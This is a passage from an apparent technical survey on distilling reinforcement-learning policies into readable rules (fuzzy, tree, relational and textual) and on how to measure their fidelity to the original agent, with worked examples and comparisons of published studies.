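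Slanted conditions, however, are hard to put into words. In the swimmer task, where a jointed body propels itself through a fluid, one condition compares a weighted sum of two joint angles, two velocities and an angular velocity with 0.4. *ORCAID* interprets this condition using only the two terms with the largest weights, as a folded swimmer with little upward speed. The readability scores come from six language models, not human readers. The models rated ORCAID's rules above ordinary trees on seven tasks, but gave the trees slightly higher average scores on the two hardest, hopper and half-cheetah.

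The rules helped find a weakness in the swimmer's teacher network. The swimmer is symmetric, so a rule for one side should also work in mirror image on the other. When mirrored rules overrode the network in the matching states, the return rose by up to 4.2%, which suggests the network had not fully learned the symmetry.

### Equally good actions

A list can also be shorter if its rules may output any of several actions that are about equally good. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) pair each recorded state with a set of acceptable actions. An action is acceptable if its probability is at least 90% of the most likely action's. If three actions have probabilities of 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23, the threshold is 0.36 and the first two are acceptable.

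They adapted CN2, a 1989 algorithm that searches for one good rule at a time. Each candidate rule's score is the share of states it covers, multiplied by the difference between its accuracy and the share of all states in which its action is acceptable. For example, suppose a rule covers 40 of 100 states and gives an acceptable action in 36 of them. If that action is acceptable in 60 of the 100 states, the score is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.12. The score is higher for rules that cover many states and are more accurate than choosing the same action in every state.

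In one example, an agent on a 20 by 20 grid has to reach the top right corner while avoiding mud near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. Standard CN2 has to pick one of the two at random for each cell, so it produces a patchwork of rules. The adapted version needs only two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules lead the agent straight through the mud, and a refinement step that restores the detour brings the total to seven rules.

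The shorter list also supports a weaker claim about the teacher. An agent that chooses between up and right at random in the open cells will contradict the rule "go right" about half the time. The two rules describe a route that is, by the agent's value estimates, nearly as good as its own, but they do not predict which way the agent will go.

The main test was a level of a Mario game with six possible actions. The agent sees the 100 squares around Mario, each with 24 possible contents, which makes 2,400 binary inputs. The method used only the squares in the upper right quadrant and found ten rules, such as moving right when there is a brick in one square and a red coin in another. Seven rules are for jumping and three are for moving right, so the list never uses the other four actions. An agent that follows it jumps too often to get high returns.

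Refinement corrects this by running the teacher, noting where the rules' actions differ from the teacher's, and learning more specific rules under each rule that failed. The refined rules earned about as much as the teacher over 50 episodes. Coppens and colleagues suggest reading the ten original rules as an overview and the refinements as details. However, the original rules play badly on their own, and the one refined rule they print has seven conditions.

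### Rules about objects and relations

All these rules refer to fixed inputs, which is awkward when a scene contains many similar objects. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a car crosses an intersection among up to 15 vehicles, each described by six numbers. A tree that tests one input at a time would need separate tests for vehicle 3 and vehicle 4, whereas a relational rule can apply to any vehicle, as in "slow down if some vehicle is crossing and is closer than 20".

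Inductive logic programming searches for such rules. A person first defines the relations, such as "is far", "is close", "is crossing" and "is in the same lane". Each recorded decision becomes an example with the facts true in that state, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. In the rules found for a DQN agent at the intersection, speed depends mainly on the distance to crossing vehicles, and the agent speeds up only if no other vehicle is in the way.

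In a second task, two robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and each sees only the 7 by 7 cells around it. Ten rules describe one robot's four actions. Under one of them, a robot carrying nothing moves forward if a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Even these short rules are easy to misread. Veronese and colleagues say a loading rule applies when the robot is one cell below a shelf, but the rule's conditions place the shelf at distance zero, in the robot's own cell.

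The rules don't account for most of the robots' actions. The activation rate, which is the share of the agent's uses of an action in which the rules also imply that action, peaked at almost 30% for the whole rule set. This measure is lenient because it doesn't penalise rules for implying other actions at the same time, so rules that implied every action in every state would get a perfect rate. At the intersection, the rate was higher for speeding up and slowing down than for keeping a constant speed, which the agent does in many different situations.

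The person who defines the relations also limits what the rules can express. If the agent relies on something that no relation describes, such as the exact speed of an approaching car, a search over rules will not find it.

### Written explanations as testable rules

Written explanations are easy to read but hard to check, so Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, convert them back into rules and test the rules. A user asks, for instance, when the agent tilts an antenna upwards. A language model translates the question into a database query, a clustering algorithm finds the conditions that are frequent in the matching records, and a fixed template turns them into a sentence such as "interference is below medium and throughput is low". Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for this last step, but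 the models dropped some of the information.

Each condition in the text then becomes a rule for the action it explains. The best of the four weights tested is similar to the certainty grade in the grid method. It is the share of recorded states meeting the condition in which the agent took that action. The weights settle conflicts when the same condition appears in the explanations of two actions. If a state meets no condition, the nearest one applies.

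The results vary widely by task. For mountain car, rules with about 16 conditions and five levels, from "very low" to "very high", matched the agent's action in 92% of the recorded states and got the car up the hill in some episodes. With only two levels, the rules still matched in 88% of states, but their recall (the share of each action's uses that they reproduce) averaged 63% over the three actions. Rules that never choose one of the three actions can average at most 67%, so these rules probably missed one action almost completely.

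In cart-pole, two-level explanations with about 14 conditions matched 73% of the actions but achieved only about 17% of the highest return in the experiments. In lunar lander, about 24 two-level conditions matched fewer than half of the actions. All these percentages come from the records used to produce the rules, so agreement on new states could be lower.

Terra and colleagues' antenna simulation shows that closer agreement with the network doesn't guarantee a higher return. Six-level rules matched 80% of the network's actions and earned 91% of its reward, while two-level rules matched only 70% but earned 98%.

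### The forms side by side

| Form | Actions | Inputs | Size | Fidelity reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules distilled from a DQN (Gevaert and colleagues) | Discrete | 2 to 8 | 2 to 6 rules | None, only return |
| Trees (Bastani and colleagues) | Discrete, some continuous | 4 to 17 | 2 to 4,879 rules | None, only return |
| Slanted rules (*ORCAID*) | Continuous, up to 6 at once | Up to 17 | 2 rules for mountain car | Mean squared error |
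| CN2 rules for Mario (Coppens and colleagues) | 6 discrete | 2,400 binary | 10 rules before refinement | None, only return |
| Relational rules for the warehouse (Veronese and colleagues) | 4 discrete | Hand-written relations | 10 rules | Activation rate of almost 30% |
| Written rules for Gymnasium tasks (Terra and colleagues) | 2 to 4 discrete | 2 to 8 | About 14 to 24 conditions | 92%, 73% and under 50% of actions |

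The fidelity column can't be used to rank the forms. Mean squared error measures how far apart two continuous actions are and depends on their scale, while accuracy counts exact matches between discrete actions. The activation rate ignores extra actions that the rules imply. Three of the six rows have no fidelity figure.

Tasks with the same name also differ. The mountain car in *ORCAID* has continuous acceleration, while Terra and colleagues' version has three actions. Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole agent has to move the cart to the right for 200 steps, but the standard task lasts 500 steps and has no such goal. Rule counts are not directly comparable either, because one *ORCAID* rule can use OR to join several conditions that a tree would list as separate rules.

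Comparisons are most reliable within a single study. *ORCAID* fitted ordinary trees and slanted rules to the same teachers, and its results support the arithmetic above: linear formulas are much more compact than constants for continuous actions. For two discrete actions and a few inputs, a tree can be as short as any fuzzy rule set, as the single question for cart-pole shows. Testing whether fuzzy rules follow a teacher more closely than a tree does requires fitting both to the same agent, so Araballi and colleagues' lunar-lander study includes a tree.

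## Measuring how faithfully rules reproduce a policy

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate and the teacher choose the same action. As an expected value, it is

F = E[1{π̂(s) = π(s)}], with the state s drawn from d,

where π is the teacher, π̂ is the surrogate and d is the state distribution. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. In practice, researchers record a set of states and count the matches, as Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) do in *ReShap*, a study of surrogates for game-playing agents.

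In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, "fidelity" means how much an agent's performance drops when researchers disturb the inputs or moments that an explanation marks as critical. These scores are not comparable with scores for how faithfully rules reproduce a policy.

### Whose states count

Suppose a surrogate matches a cart-pole agent in 99% of states where the pole leans less than 2°, in 80% of states between 2° and 6°, and in 50% of states beyond 6°. Its overall fidelity depends on how much weight each range gets.

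| Lean of the pole | Agreement | Share of the teacher's states | Share of the surrogate's states | Share if all angles count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2° | 99% | 95% | 60% | 17% |
| 2° to 6° | 80% | 5% | 30% | 33% |
| 6° to 12° | 50% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Fidelity | | 98% | 88% | 68% |

The same rules score 98%, 88% or 68% depending on the distribution of states they are tested on, so a fidelity figure means little unless that distribution is reported. Bewley treats the teacher's own states as the default for explaining an agent, because fidelity on those states shows how often the rules describe what the agent actually does. But *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which distils agents into ordered rules in the programming language Prolog, notes that a state the teacher almost never visits adds almost nothing to the disagreement rate. If an agent brakes wrongly in an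 emergency that occurs once in 100,000 steps, rules that leave out this fault score almost as high as rules that include it.

As with fitting, the states the surrogate itself visits are the right choice if the rules are going to run the system. They make comparisons harder, however, because each rule set leads to different states and so is scored on different ones. With a uniform distribution, every rule set can be scored on the same states, including rare ones, but some of these states are combinations of inputs that never occur, and the score depends on how wide a range the researcher chooses. Bewley's remaining option is to score the rules only on selected states, such as those with a large influence on the return or those relevant to a particular question about the agent.

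### When one action dominates

A hypothetical lunar lander coasts in 900 of 1,000 recorded states and fires its engine in the other 100. The single rule "always coast" has a fidelity of 90%, but it does not explain when the engine fires, which is the only thing about this agent that needs explaining. The table compares this rule with two invented rule sets that include rules for firing the engine.

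| Rule set | Coasting matched | Firing matched | Fidelity | Average of the two actions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coast | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Fires too readily | 820 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 90% | 86% | 0.56 |
| Fires too rarely | 895 of 900 | 45 of 100 | 94% | 72% | 0.57 |

Kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for chance agreement. It equals (F − C)/(1 − C), where C is the agreement expected if both policies kept their overall action frequencies but chose actions independently of the state. "Always coast" has C = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so its kappa is (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0. The second rule set coasts in 840 states and fires in 160, so C = 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772 and its kappa is 0.56.

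The other remedy is to measure agreement separately for each action. The average of these figures is called balanced accuracy. The last two rule sets have almost the same kappa, and only the per-action figures show that one misses a fifth of the firings while the other misses more than half. Average recall showed a similar gap in Terra and colleagues' mountain-car rules.

Real agents can be even more one-sided than the lander. One of Qian and colleagues' agents, trained with the A2C algorithm on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Every surrogate matched it perfectly, a result Qian and colleagues discount as uninformative. Kappa is undefined here because C is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. Unlike "always coast", the one-line rule for this agent correctly describes what it did, but the perfect score is no evidence that the extraction method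 works on other agents.

A different correction is needed if the teacher chooses its actions at random. If it pushes right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4 in some state, a surrogate that always pushes right there matches it 60% of the time, and no deterministic rule can do better. A second draw from the teacher itself would match the first only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which builds a surrogate for an agent based on a language model, therefore divides the surrogate's balanced accuracy by the teacher's own score when it decides again from the same information.

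The Prolog study instead compares its rules with a deterministic version of the teacher that always takes the teacher's most probable action. This gives the rules a fixed target, but the deterministic version can receive more or less reward than the original agent, so the comparison doesn't exactly measure fidelity to the agent in use.

### Distance, cost, trajectories and return

Requiring exact matches is too strict for continuous actions, since two steering angles almost never agree to the last decimal. The usual measure is the mean squared error, which can hide how the errors are distributed. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, one rule set might be off by 0.1 in every state, while another might be exact in 99 states out of 100 and off by 1 in the other. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, but the second occasionally makes a steering error of half the full range.

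Counting an action as a match when it falls within a tolerance of the teacher's action distinguishes the two rule sets, but the scores depend on the tolerance. At 0.2 the first rule set scores 100% and the second 99%, while at 0.05 the first scores 0% and the second still 99%. Neither measure accounts for the direction of errors, which matters because a car that always steers slightly too far left will leave the road, while one whose errors alternate may not. The mean squared error can also be compared with a baseline by dividing it by the variance of the teacher's actions. A surrogate that always outputs the average action, the continuous equivalent of "always coast", then scores 1.

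Another approach weights each state by how much a mistake there would reduce the return, as VIPER does when it samples its training data. Suppose a wrong action reduces the lander's return by 5 points in each of the 100 firing states and by 0.1 points in each of the 900 coasting states. Weighted agreement is then 15% for "always coast", 82% for the rules that fire too readily and 53% for those that fire too rarely.

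The weighting has drawbacks for explanation. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER's loss does not explicitly measure similarity to the teacher and steers the surrogate towards reward instead. Disagreements that barely reduce the expected reward hardly count, even if they are frequent and follow a pattern a reader would want to know about. The weights also depend on the teacher's own value estimates. If those estimates wrongly imply that a dangerous state is harmless, that state gets a low weight, although it is where a reader would hope to find the fault.

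Comparing whole trajectories, for example by plotting both policies' actions over time, is an unreliable way to measure fidelity. Bewley criticizes a 2019 study by Nageshrao, Costa and Filev for doing this with a car-following controller and the TSK rules that approximate it. After a few seconds the two controllers are in different states, so a difference between their outputs at a given moment does not necessarily mean they would act differently in the same state. Even two cars with identical rules would accelerate differently if one started a metre further back.

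A more careful version compares how often each policy visits each state-action pair. According to Bewley, only one policy produces any given distribution of these visits, so a distance of zero between the two distributions would mean a perfect copy. A short rule list will not reach zero, however, and a smaller distance does not always mean higher fidelity.

Return is the measure that researchers report most often, and it is the least informative about imitation. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, introduced a method later called SILVER and judged its surrogates by return alone. They fitted one linear rule to each of three cart-pole agents, trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, and all three rules reached the full return of 500 in ten test episodes. With x for the cart's position, v for its velocity, θ for the pole's angle and ω for its angular velocity, two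 of the rules are:

- DQN: push left if −0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018 is positive, otherwise push right.
- PPO: push left if −0.193x − 0.523v − θ − ω + 0.0014 is positive, otherwise push right.

Suppose the cart stands still one unit right of centre, with an upright pole turning left at 0.3 radians per second. The first formula gives −0.22, so the cart goes right, and the second gives 0.11, so it goes left. If the two rules were swapped, both would still score 500, but each would describe the wrong agent. In mountain car, the rules for the PPO and A2C agents earned more than the agents did, and all three rules had steadier returns than the agents they were meant to reproduce. Li and colleagues count this steadiness as an advantage. That is true if the rules replace the agents, but the steadiness also shows that the rules do not reproduce the agents' less reliable behaviour.

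### Small errors over long episodes

A surrogate that agrees with the teacher in 99% of steps will disagree with it twice, on average, in a 200-step episode. If errors are independent, the chance of an episode with no disagreements is 0.99^200, or about 13%. For a 500-step cart-pole episode, it is below 1%. To complete 90% of 200-step episodes without a disagreement, a surrogate would have to match the teacher in 99.95% of steps.

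Errors are rarely independent, because consecutive states are similar and a rule that is wrong in one is often wrong in the next. If the rules disagree with the teacher on 1% of steps, and the disagreements come in runs of ten, a 200-step episode has 0.2 runs on average, and about 82% of episodes have none. This calculation assumes that the teacher chooses the actions. When the rules choose them, a first mistake can lead to states the teacher never visited, where further mistakes are more likely.

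Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a surrogate's expected total loss exceeds its teacher's by at most T²ε, where T is the number of steps, the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and ε is the surrogate's error rate on the teacher's states. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability about ε each time, and can increase the loss on up to T remaining steps. With T = 200 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 400, but the total loss can't exceed 200, so 99% agreement guarantees nothing about the return. To guarantee an excess loss of at most 10, agreement must be at least 99.975%.

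Corrective data can improve the guarantee. In DAGGER, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the surrogate acts and the teacher labels the states it reaches. The limit becomes uTε plus a term that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate on the surrogate's own states, and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong push loses at most 5 steps, with T = 200 and ε = 0.01, the main term is 5 × 200 × 0.01 = 10 steps.

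This improvement depends on the teacher's ability to recover. If a single wrong push at the start of an episode can drop the pole, u is about 200 and the limit returns to 400. A short rule list may also have a higher ε on the surrogate's states than on the teacher's, because the same few rules have to cover a wider range of situations.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves that rules which disagree with the deterministic teacher in a share ε of its states lose at most 2Rε/(1 − γ)² in discounted return, where R is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, 1% disagreement gives a bound of 200, which is the full range of possible returns, from −100 to +100. Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A reduction from apprenticeship learning to classification*, prove that the gap in expected return is at most of order √ε, so an error rate 100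 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller.

These limits describe the worst case, and a surrogate with 99% agreement often performs well. They also matter less to a reader who watches the agent and consults the rules at each step, because a wrong prediction does not change the agent's next state. At 99% agreement, such a reader is wrong on about one step in a hundred. If the reader instead uses the rules to forecast a whole episode from its first state, one wrong prediction can lead to others, as it can when the surrogate chooses the actions.

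### High fidelity with poor play, and the reverse

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER to Atari games and reports fidelity alongside return. The method starts from Shapley values, which divide a policy's output among its inputs by how much each contributes. It groups the recorded states into as many clusters as there are actions and looks for one state on the boundary between each pair of clusters. The teacher labels these boundary states with its actions, and the surrogate learns only from them. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so 1,000 recorded episodes yield 36 training examples. Road Runner has 18 actions and yields 153 examples.

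In two cases, the share of actions a surrogate matched was a poor guide to how well it played. For the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, logistic regression (which computes a probability for each action from weighted sums of the inputs) matched 82.9% of the actions but played noticeably worse than the agent. For the DQN agent in Road Runner, a decision tree matched only 54.7% of the actions but played slightly better than the agent.

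*ReShap*, the successor to this work, drops the boundary states and fits each surrogate to every state the teacher visited. Qian and colleagues no longer cite either fidelity figure in their discussion. Logistic regression still falls short of the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, now earning 74.1% of its return. The Road Runner tree, which previously beat its DQN teacher, now earns 98.9% of the teacher's return.

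The change of method may not be the only cause. In the earlier study, the surrogate for the A2C agent in Road Runner chose among five actions, but in *ReShap* that agent always takes the same action, so either the agents or the way of running them must also have changed.

In *ReShap*, the clearest mismatch between fidelity and return comes from lunar lander. A tree matched the DQN agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression matched it in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. Logistic regression clearly landed better, but these percentages exaggerate the difference if the agent earned little. It probably did, because a third surrogate, linear regression, earned −1,471% of the agent's return. If the agent had earned 200, usually considered a good landing, linear regression would have earned about −2,900.

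Linear regression failed because it treats the action numbers as quantities. In lunar lander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the data are split evenly between left and right, the regression averages 1 and 3 to get 2 and fires the main engine, which the teacher never did in those states.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary diagnostic. For explaining the agent, fidelity should come first, because a surrogate that earns twice the DQN agent's return hides the agent's weaknesses. The tree is not a good explanation either, since it chooses a different action from the agent in more than one state in five.

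Qian and colleagues print their trees cut to depth three so that people can read them, but they report fidelity and return for the full trees. The fidelity of the printed rules is therefore unknown. A score applies only to the exact rule set it was measured on, including its rounding, simplifications and method for combining rules.

### Fidelity as part of the reward

Liu and colleagues tried to get both fidelity and return by putting fidelity into the quantity that extraction maximizes. Their method, FIPE, scores a surrogate by

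return − η(π(a|s) − π̂(a|s))²,

where π(a|s) and π̂(a|s) are the probabilities that the teacher and the surrogate give to an action, and η sets the importance of fidelity. If the teacher gives an action a probability of 0.9 and the surrogate gives it 0.7, the penalty is 0.04η. If the teacher is certain of an action that the surrogate never takes, the penalty is η.

In the practical version, a mixture of the teacher and the surrogate plays, and the algorithm adds this play to the record and fits a new surrogate to it. It keeps the new surrogate only if it scores better than the old one, including the penalty. The algorithm then uses small test matches to rank up to ten saved surrogates, and removes the weakest when the list is full. The method assumes that the teacher has stopped learning.

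Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The table shows two of the three tasks, 3m (three marines on each side) and 8m (eight on each side). Their "consistency" measure is the share of matching actions, which this report calls fidelity. Each result is an average over ten training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

| Surrogate | Fidelity, 3m | Win rate, 3m | Fidelity, 8m | Win rate, 8m |
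|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAGGER | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the small battle, FIPE's tree matched the teacher far more often than the other two trees and won more often. In the large battle, it gained less than three percentage points of fidelity and still lost three games out of four. The two models at the bottom won many more of the large battles, but neither consists of if-then rules. The nearest-neighbour model compares the current state with stored examples, and the support vector machine separates actions with boundaries that are usually hard to put into words.

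Fidelity is also less closely tied to success in the large battle than in lunar lander. VIPER's tree and FIPE's support vector machine match the teacher almost equally often, at 76.5% and 76.9%, but the tree wins 0.7% of its games and the support vector machine wins 78.8%. The two evidently disagree with the teacher in different states or choose very different actions when they disagree, which an average over all states cannot show.

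Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty does not reduce return in the long run, because it shrinks to zero as the surrogate converges on the teacher. This holds only if the surrogate can represent the teacher's policy, which a short rule list usually can't. The penalty then stays above zero, and η determines how much fidelity the method gives up for return. Their overall score, the average of fidelity and normalized reward, does not show this tradeoff. A surrogate with fidelity 0.9 and reward 0.5 scores 0.7, as does one with fidelity 0.5 and reward 0.9, although only the first is of much use as an explanation.

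### Copying an agent or building a readable one

Bewley rejects such compromises altogether. He extends to agents a distinction that Zhou drew for classifiers, between extracting rules to use them and extracting rules to understand the network. In his view, someone who wants a readable agent should maximize return. The network then serves only as a source of training data and can be discarded once the rules perform well enough. Someone who wants to understand an existing agent should maximize fidelity and use the rules to examine that agent, rather than run them as a policy.

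His argument depends on the two aims conflicting whenever the teacher is imperfect. In a state where the teacher acts badly, the rules can either copy the mistake or correct it. Earning the same return as the teacher doesn't show that the rules reproduce its policy, because very different policies can earn equal returns.

In earlier work, Bewley and two colleagues trained decision trees to imitate car-driving policies and found that the most accurate copies did not drive best. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of actions on unseen test data. Medium-sized trees were less accurate but about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

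The separation is less clear when rules are meant to replace an agent whose behaviour has already been approved, for example by a safety inspector. The rules then have to perform well and also behave like the agent. Fidelity measured on the states the surrogate itself visits suits this case better than an average of fidelity and return, because it shows whether the rules do what the approved agent would have done in those states.

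Return can also be useful as a warning during extraction. If rules match the teacher in 99% of states and still crash, the remaining 1% must contain or lead to something important, and the crashes show where to look. Grading the explanation by return is a different use, which Bewley finds in several studies that train for fidelity and then report only reward. One of them, from 2019, fitted a soft decision tree, whose branches have gradual boundaries, to an agent playing a Mario game. The tree's reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's and did not improve when raising the depth from six to seven doubled the tree's size. Reward alone could not show whether the larger tree copied the agent more closely.

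## The trade-off between fidelity and simplicity

A longer rule set can usually match more of the teacher's decisions, but it takes longer to read and is harder to remember. Gevaert and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the number of rules before distillation. The alternative is to search for good rule sets of many sizes and choose among them afterwards, an approach that Ishibuchi's group developed for fuzzy classifiers.

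### Three objectives

*Multiobjective Optimization in Linguistic Rule Extraction from Numerical Data* states three objectives: maximize the rule set's performance, minimize the number of rules and minimize their total length. A rule's length is the number of conditions in its antecedent, so inputs the rule doesn't use don't count. A classifier's performance is the number of examples it classifies correctly. For a surrogate, the natural equivalent is the number of recorded decisions it matches.

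One rule set dominates another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. A rule set is non-dominated if no other candidate dominates it. Here are five invented candidates for a record of 1,000 decisions.

| Rule set | Decisions matched | Rules | Conditions | Non-dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 880 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| C | 890 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
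| D | 885 | 5 | 12 | No, C dominates it |
| E | 960 | 8 | 24 | Yes |

D matches fewer decisions than C and has more rules and conditions, so there is no reason to choose it on these criteria. The other four are all reasonable choices, depending on how much a reader is willing to study.

A simpler approach gives each rule set a single score. Ishibuchi and Nojima (2007) recount in *Analysis of Interpretability-Accuracy Tradeoff of Fuzzy Systems* that their group did this in the mid-1990s by subtracting a weighted count of rules from a weighted count of correct classifications. If each matched decision adds one point and each rule or condition subtracts one, E scores highest with 960 − 8 − 24 = 928. If each rule or condition subtracts five points instead, B scores highest with 880 − 35 = 845. No choice of weights gives C the highest score, although a reader who will study at most four rules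 would pick it. A search for non-dominated rule sets finds all four sets, and the reader can see how much fidelity each extra rule adds.

Ishibuchi and Nojima ran such a search on six standard classification data sets. For each input, a rule could use one of 14 fuzzy sets or ignore the input, which gives about 2.6 billion possible antecedents for eight inputs. A genetic algorithm kept 200 rule sets at a time and recombined the better ones for 5,000 generations, so it examined a million rule sets per run.

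In one run, rules were fitted to half of a diabetes data set with 768 cases and tested on the other half. A single rule misclassified 31.8% of the training half, two rules misclassified 18.4%, and larger rule sets did better still. On the test half, the same two rules misclassified 26.5%, and adding more rules increased the error somewhat. In another run, using more conditions also reduced training error, from 26.9% for a pair of rules with one condition between them to 19.6% for a pair with six.

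Across the six data sets, extra rules reduced the training error in much the same way, but the test error followed a different pattern in each. A trade-off curve based on the states used for fitting can therefore exaggerate the benefit of extra rules. This problem should be milder for surrogates because a deterministic teacher always takes the same action in the same state, whereas two patients with identical measurements can have different diagnoses. The teacher can also label as many new states as the extraction needs.

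### Fitting rules separately or together

The three objectives leave out the consequents, which hold much of the content of a TSK rule. People read such a rule as a statement about a region of states, for example how hard the agent pushes when the pole leans right. The rule set's action is an average over all the rules that fire, which can be accurate even if the individual rules are wrong.

Suppose a teacher pushes with a force of −0.6 when the pole leans 6° left, 0 when it is upright and +0.6 when it leans 6° right. Two rules with constant consequents imitate it, one for "leans left" and one for "leans right". Their fuzzy sets are so wide that a pole leaning 6° right has a membership of 0.6 in "leans right" and 0.4 in "leans left". An upright pole has a membership of 0.5 in both.

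Joint fitting chooses both consequents to minimize the error of the averaged action. The resulting values, +3 and −3, reproduce all three pushes exactly; for example, 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. But the rule "IF the pole leans right THEN push right with a force of 3" describes a push five times as strong as the teacher's strongest.

Local fitting chooses each rule's consequent separately to minimize that rule's error, with each state weighted by the rule's firing strength. For "leans right", this gives (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.4 × 0.6)/1.5 = 0.08. This value accurately describes the teacher's average push where the rule fires, but the two rules together then produce almost no push. The table shows the same calculation for narrower sets, where a pole 6° to the right belongs fully to "leans right" and not at all to "leans left".

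| Fuzzy sets | Fitting | Consequents | Push at 6° right (teacher: 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Joint | +3 and −3 | 0.60 |
| Wide | Local | +0.08 and −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Narrow | Joint | +0.6 and −0.6 | 0.60 |
| Narrow | Local | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.40 |

Yen, Wang and Gillespie (1998), in *Improving the interpretability of TSK fuzzy models*, pointed out that most algorithms of the time fitted TSK rules jointly, and that the individual rules often behaved erratically even when the overall output was accurate. Their algorithm accounts for error in both the overall output and the individual rules, and lets the user set the balance. Johansen, Shorten and Murray-Smith (2000), in *On the Interpretation and Identification of Dynamic Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Models*, note that the individual rules matter in practice because many applications use the local formulas on their own.

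A compromise between the two errors does not always give readable rules. With the wide sets above, weighting the joint error at 99% and the local error at 1% gives consequents of ±2.2 and a push of 0.44 at 6°. The individual rules still overstate every push the teacher makes, and the rule set as a whole produces over a quarter less than the correct force.

Reducing the overlap between fuzzy sets helps more. In *Fuzzy Modeling with Local and Global Objectives*, Yen and Gillespie (1999) adjust the sets so that each covers a region that a single formula can model easily. In *Extracting Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Rules with Interpretable Submodels via Regularization of Linguistic Modifiers*, Zhou and Gan (2009) found that some rules still behaved oddly under Yen and colleagues' combined objective, which does not require the fuzzy sets to be distinct. Zhou and Gan widen the part of each set where membership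 is close to 1 and shrink the overlaps. In the extreme case, the fuzzy sets become ordinary intervals with sharp boundaries. They warn that more readable local formulas generally make the whole model less accurate.

Gevaert and colleagues' distillation adjusts all the rules jointly, whereas Araballi and colleagues fit each rule locally, which should make each formula easier to read on its own.

### Sixteen fuzzy rules and a 16-leaf tree

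Araballi and colleagues imitate an agent that controls the continuous version of Lunar Lander. The agent receives eight inputs: two for position, two for velocity, the angle, the angular velocity and two for leg contact. It outputs two numbers from −1 to 1, one for the main engine and one for the side thrusters.

1. Train the teacher, a PPO network with two layers of 64 units, for 50,000 steps, after which its return is above 200. Record 5,000 of its decisions and set 1,000 aside for validation.
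2. Choose the number of rules and sort the states into that many clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each state to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its states.
3. Turn each cluster into an antecedent with one fuzzy set per input. The cluster's centre and spread determine the centre and width of each set. The sets are either Gaussian or triangular, and a triangular set falls in a straight line from 1 at its centre to 0 at 1.5 standard deviations.
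4. Fit each rule's linear formula by ridge regression, which minimizes Σ α(a − w·s − b)² + λ‖w‖². Here s is a recorded state, a is the teacher's action, α is the rule's firing strength, w holds the coefficients and b is a constant. The last term, with λ = 0.1, penalizes large coefficients.
5. In a new state, average the rules' outputs, weighted by firing strength.

Araballi and colleagues ran every experiment with five random seeds. Their baselines were a decision tree with at most 16 leaves and a neural network with 32 hidden units. They also compared trajectories using dynamic time warping, which measures how far apart two sequences are after stretching them in time to align them.

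| Surrogate | Fidelity | Mean squared error | DTW distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 triangular rules | 97.8% | 0.0007 | Not reported |
| 8 triangular rules | 95.8% | 0.0012 | Not reported |
| 16 triangular rules | 81.5% | 0.0053 | 1.05 |
| 16 Gaussian rules | 81.4% | 0.0037 | 0.87 |
| 16-leaf tree | 60.1% | 0.0074 | 1.32 |
| Small neural network | 96.8% | 0.0016 | 0.55 |

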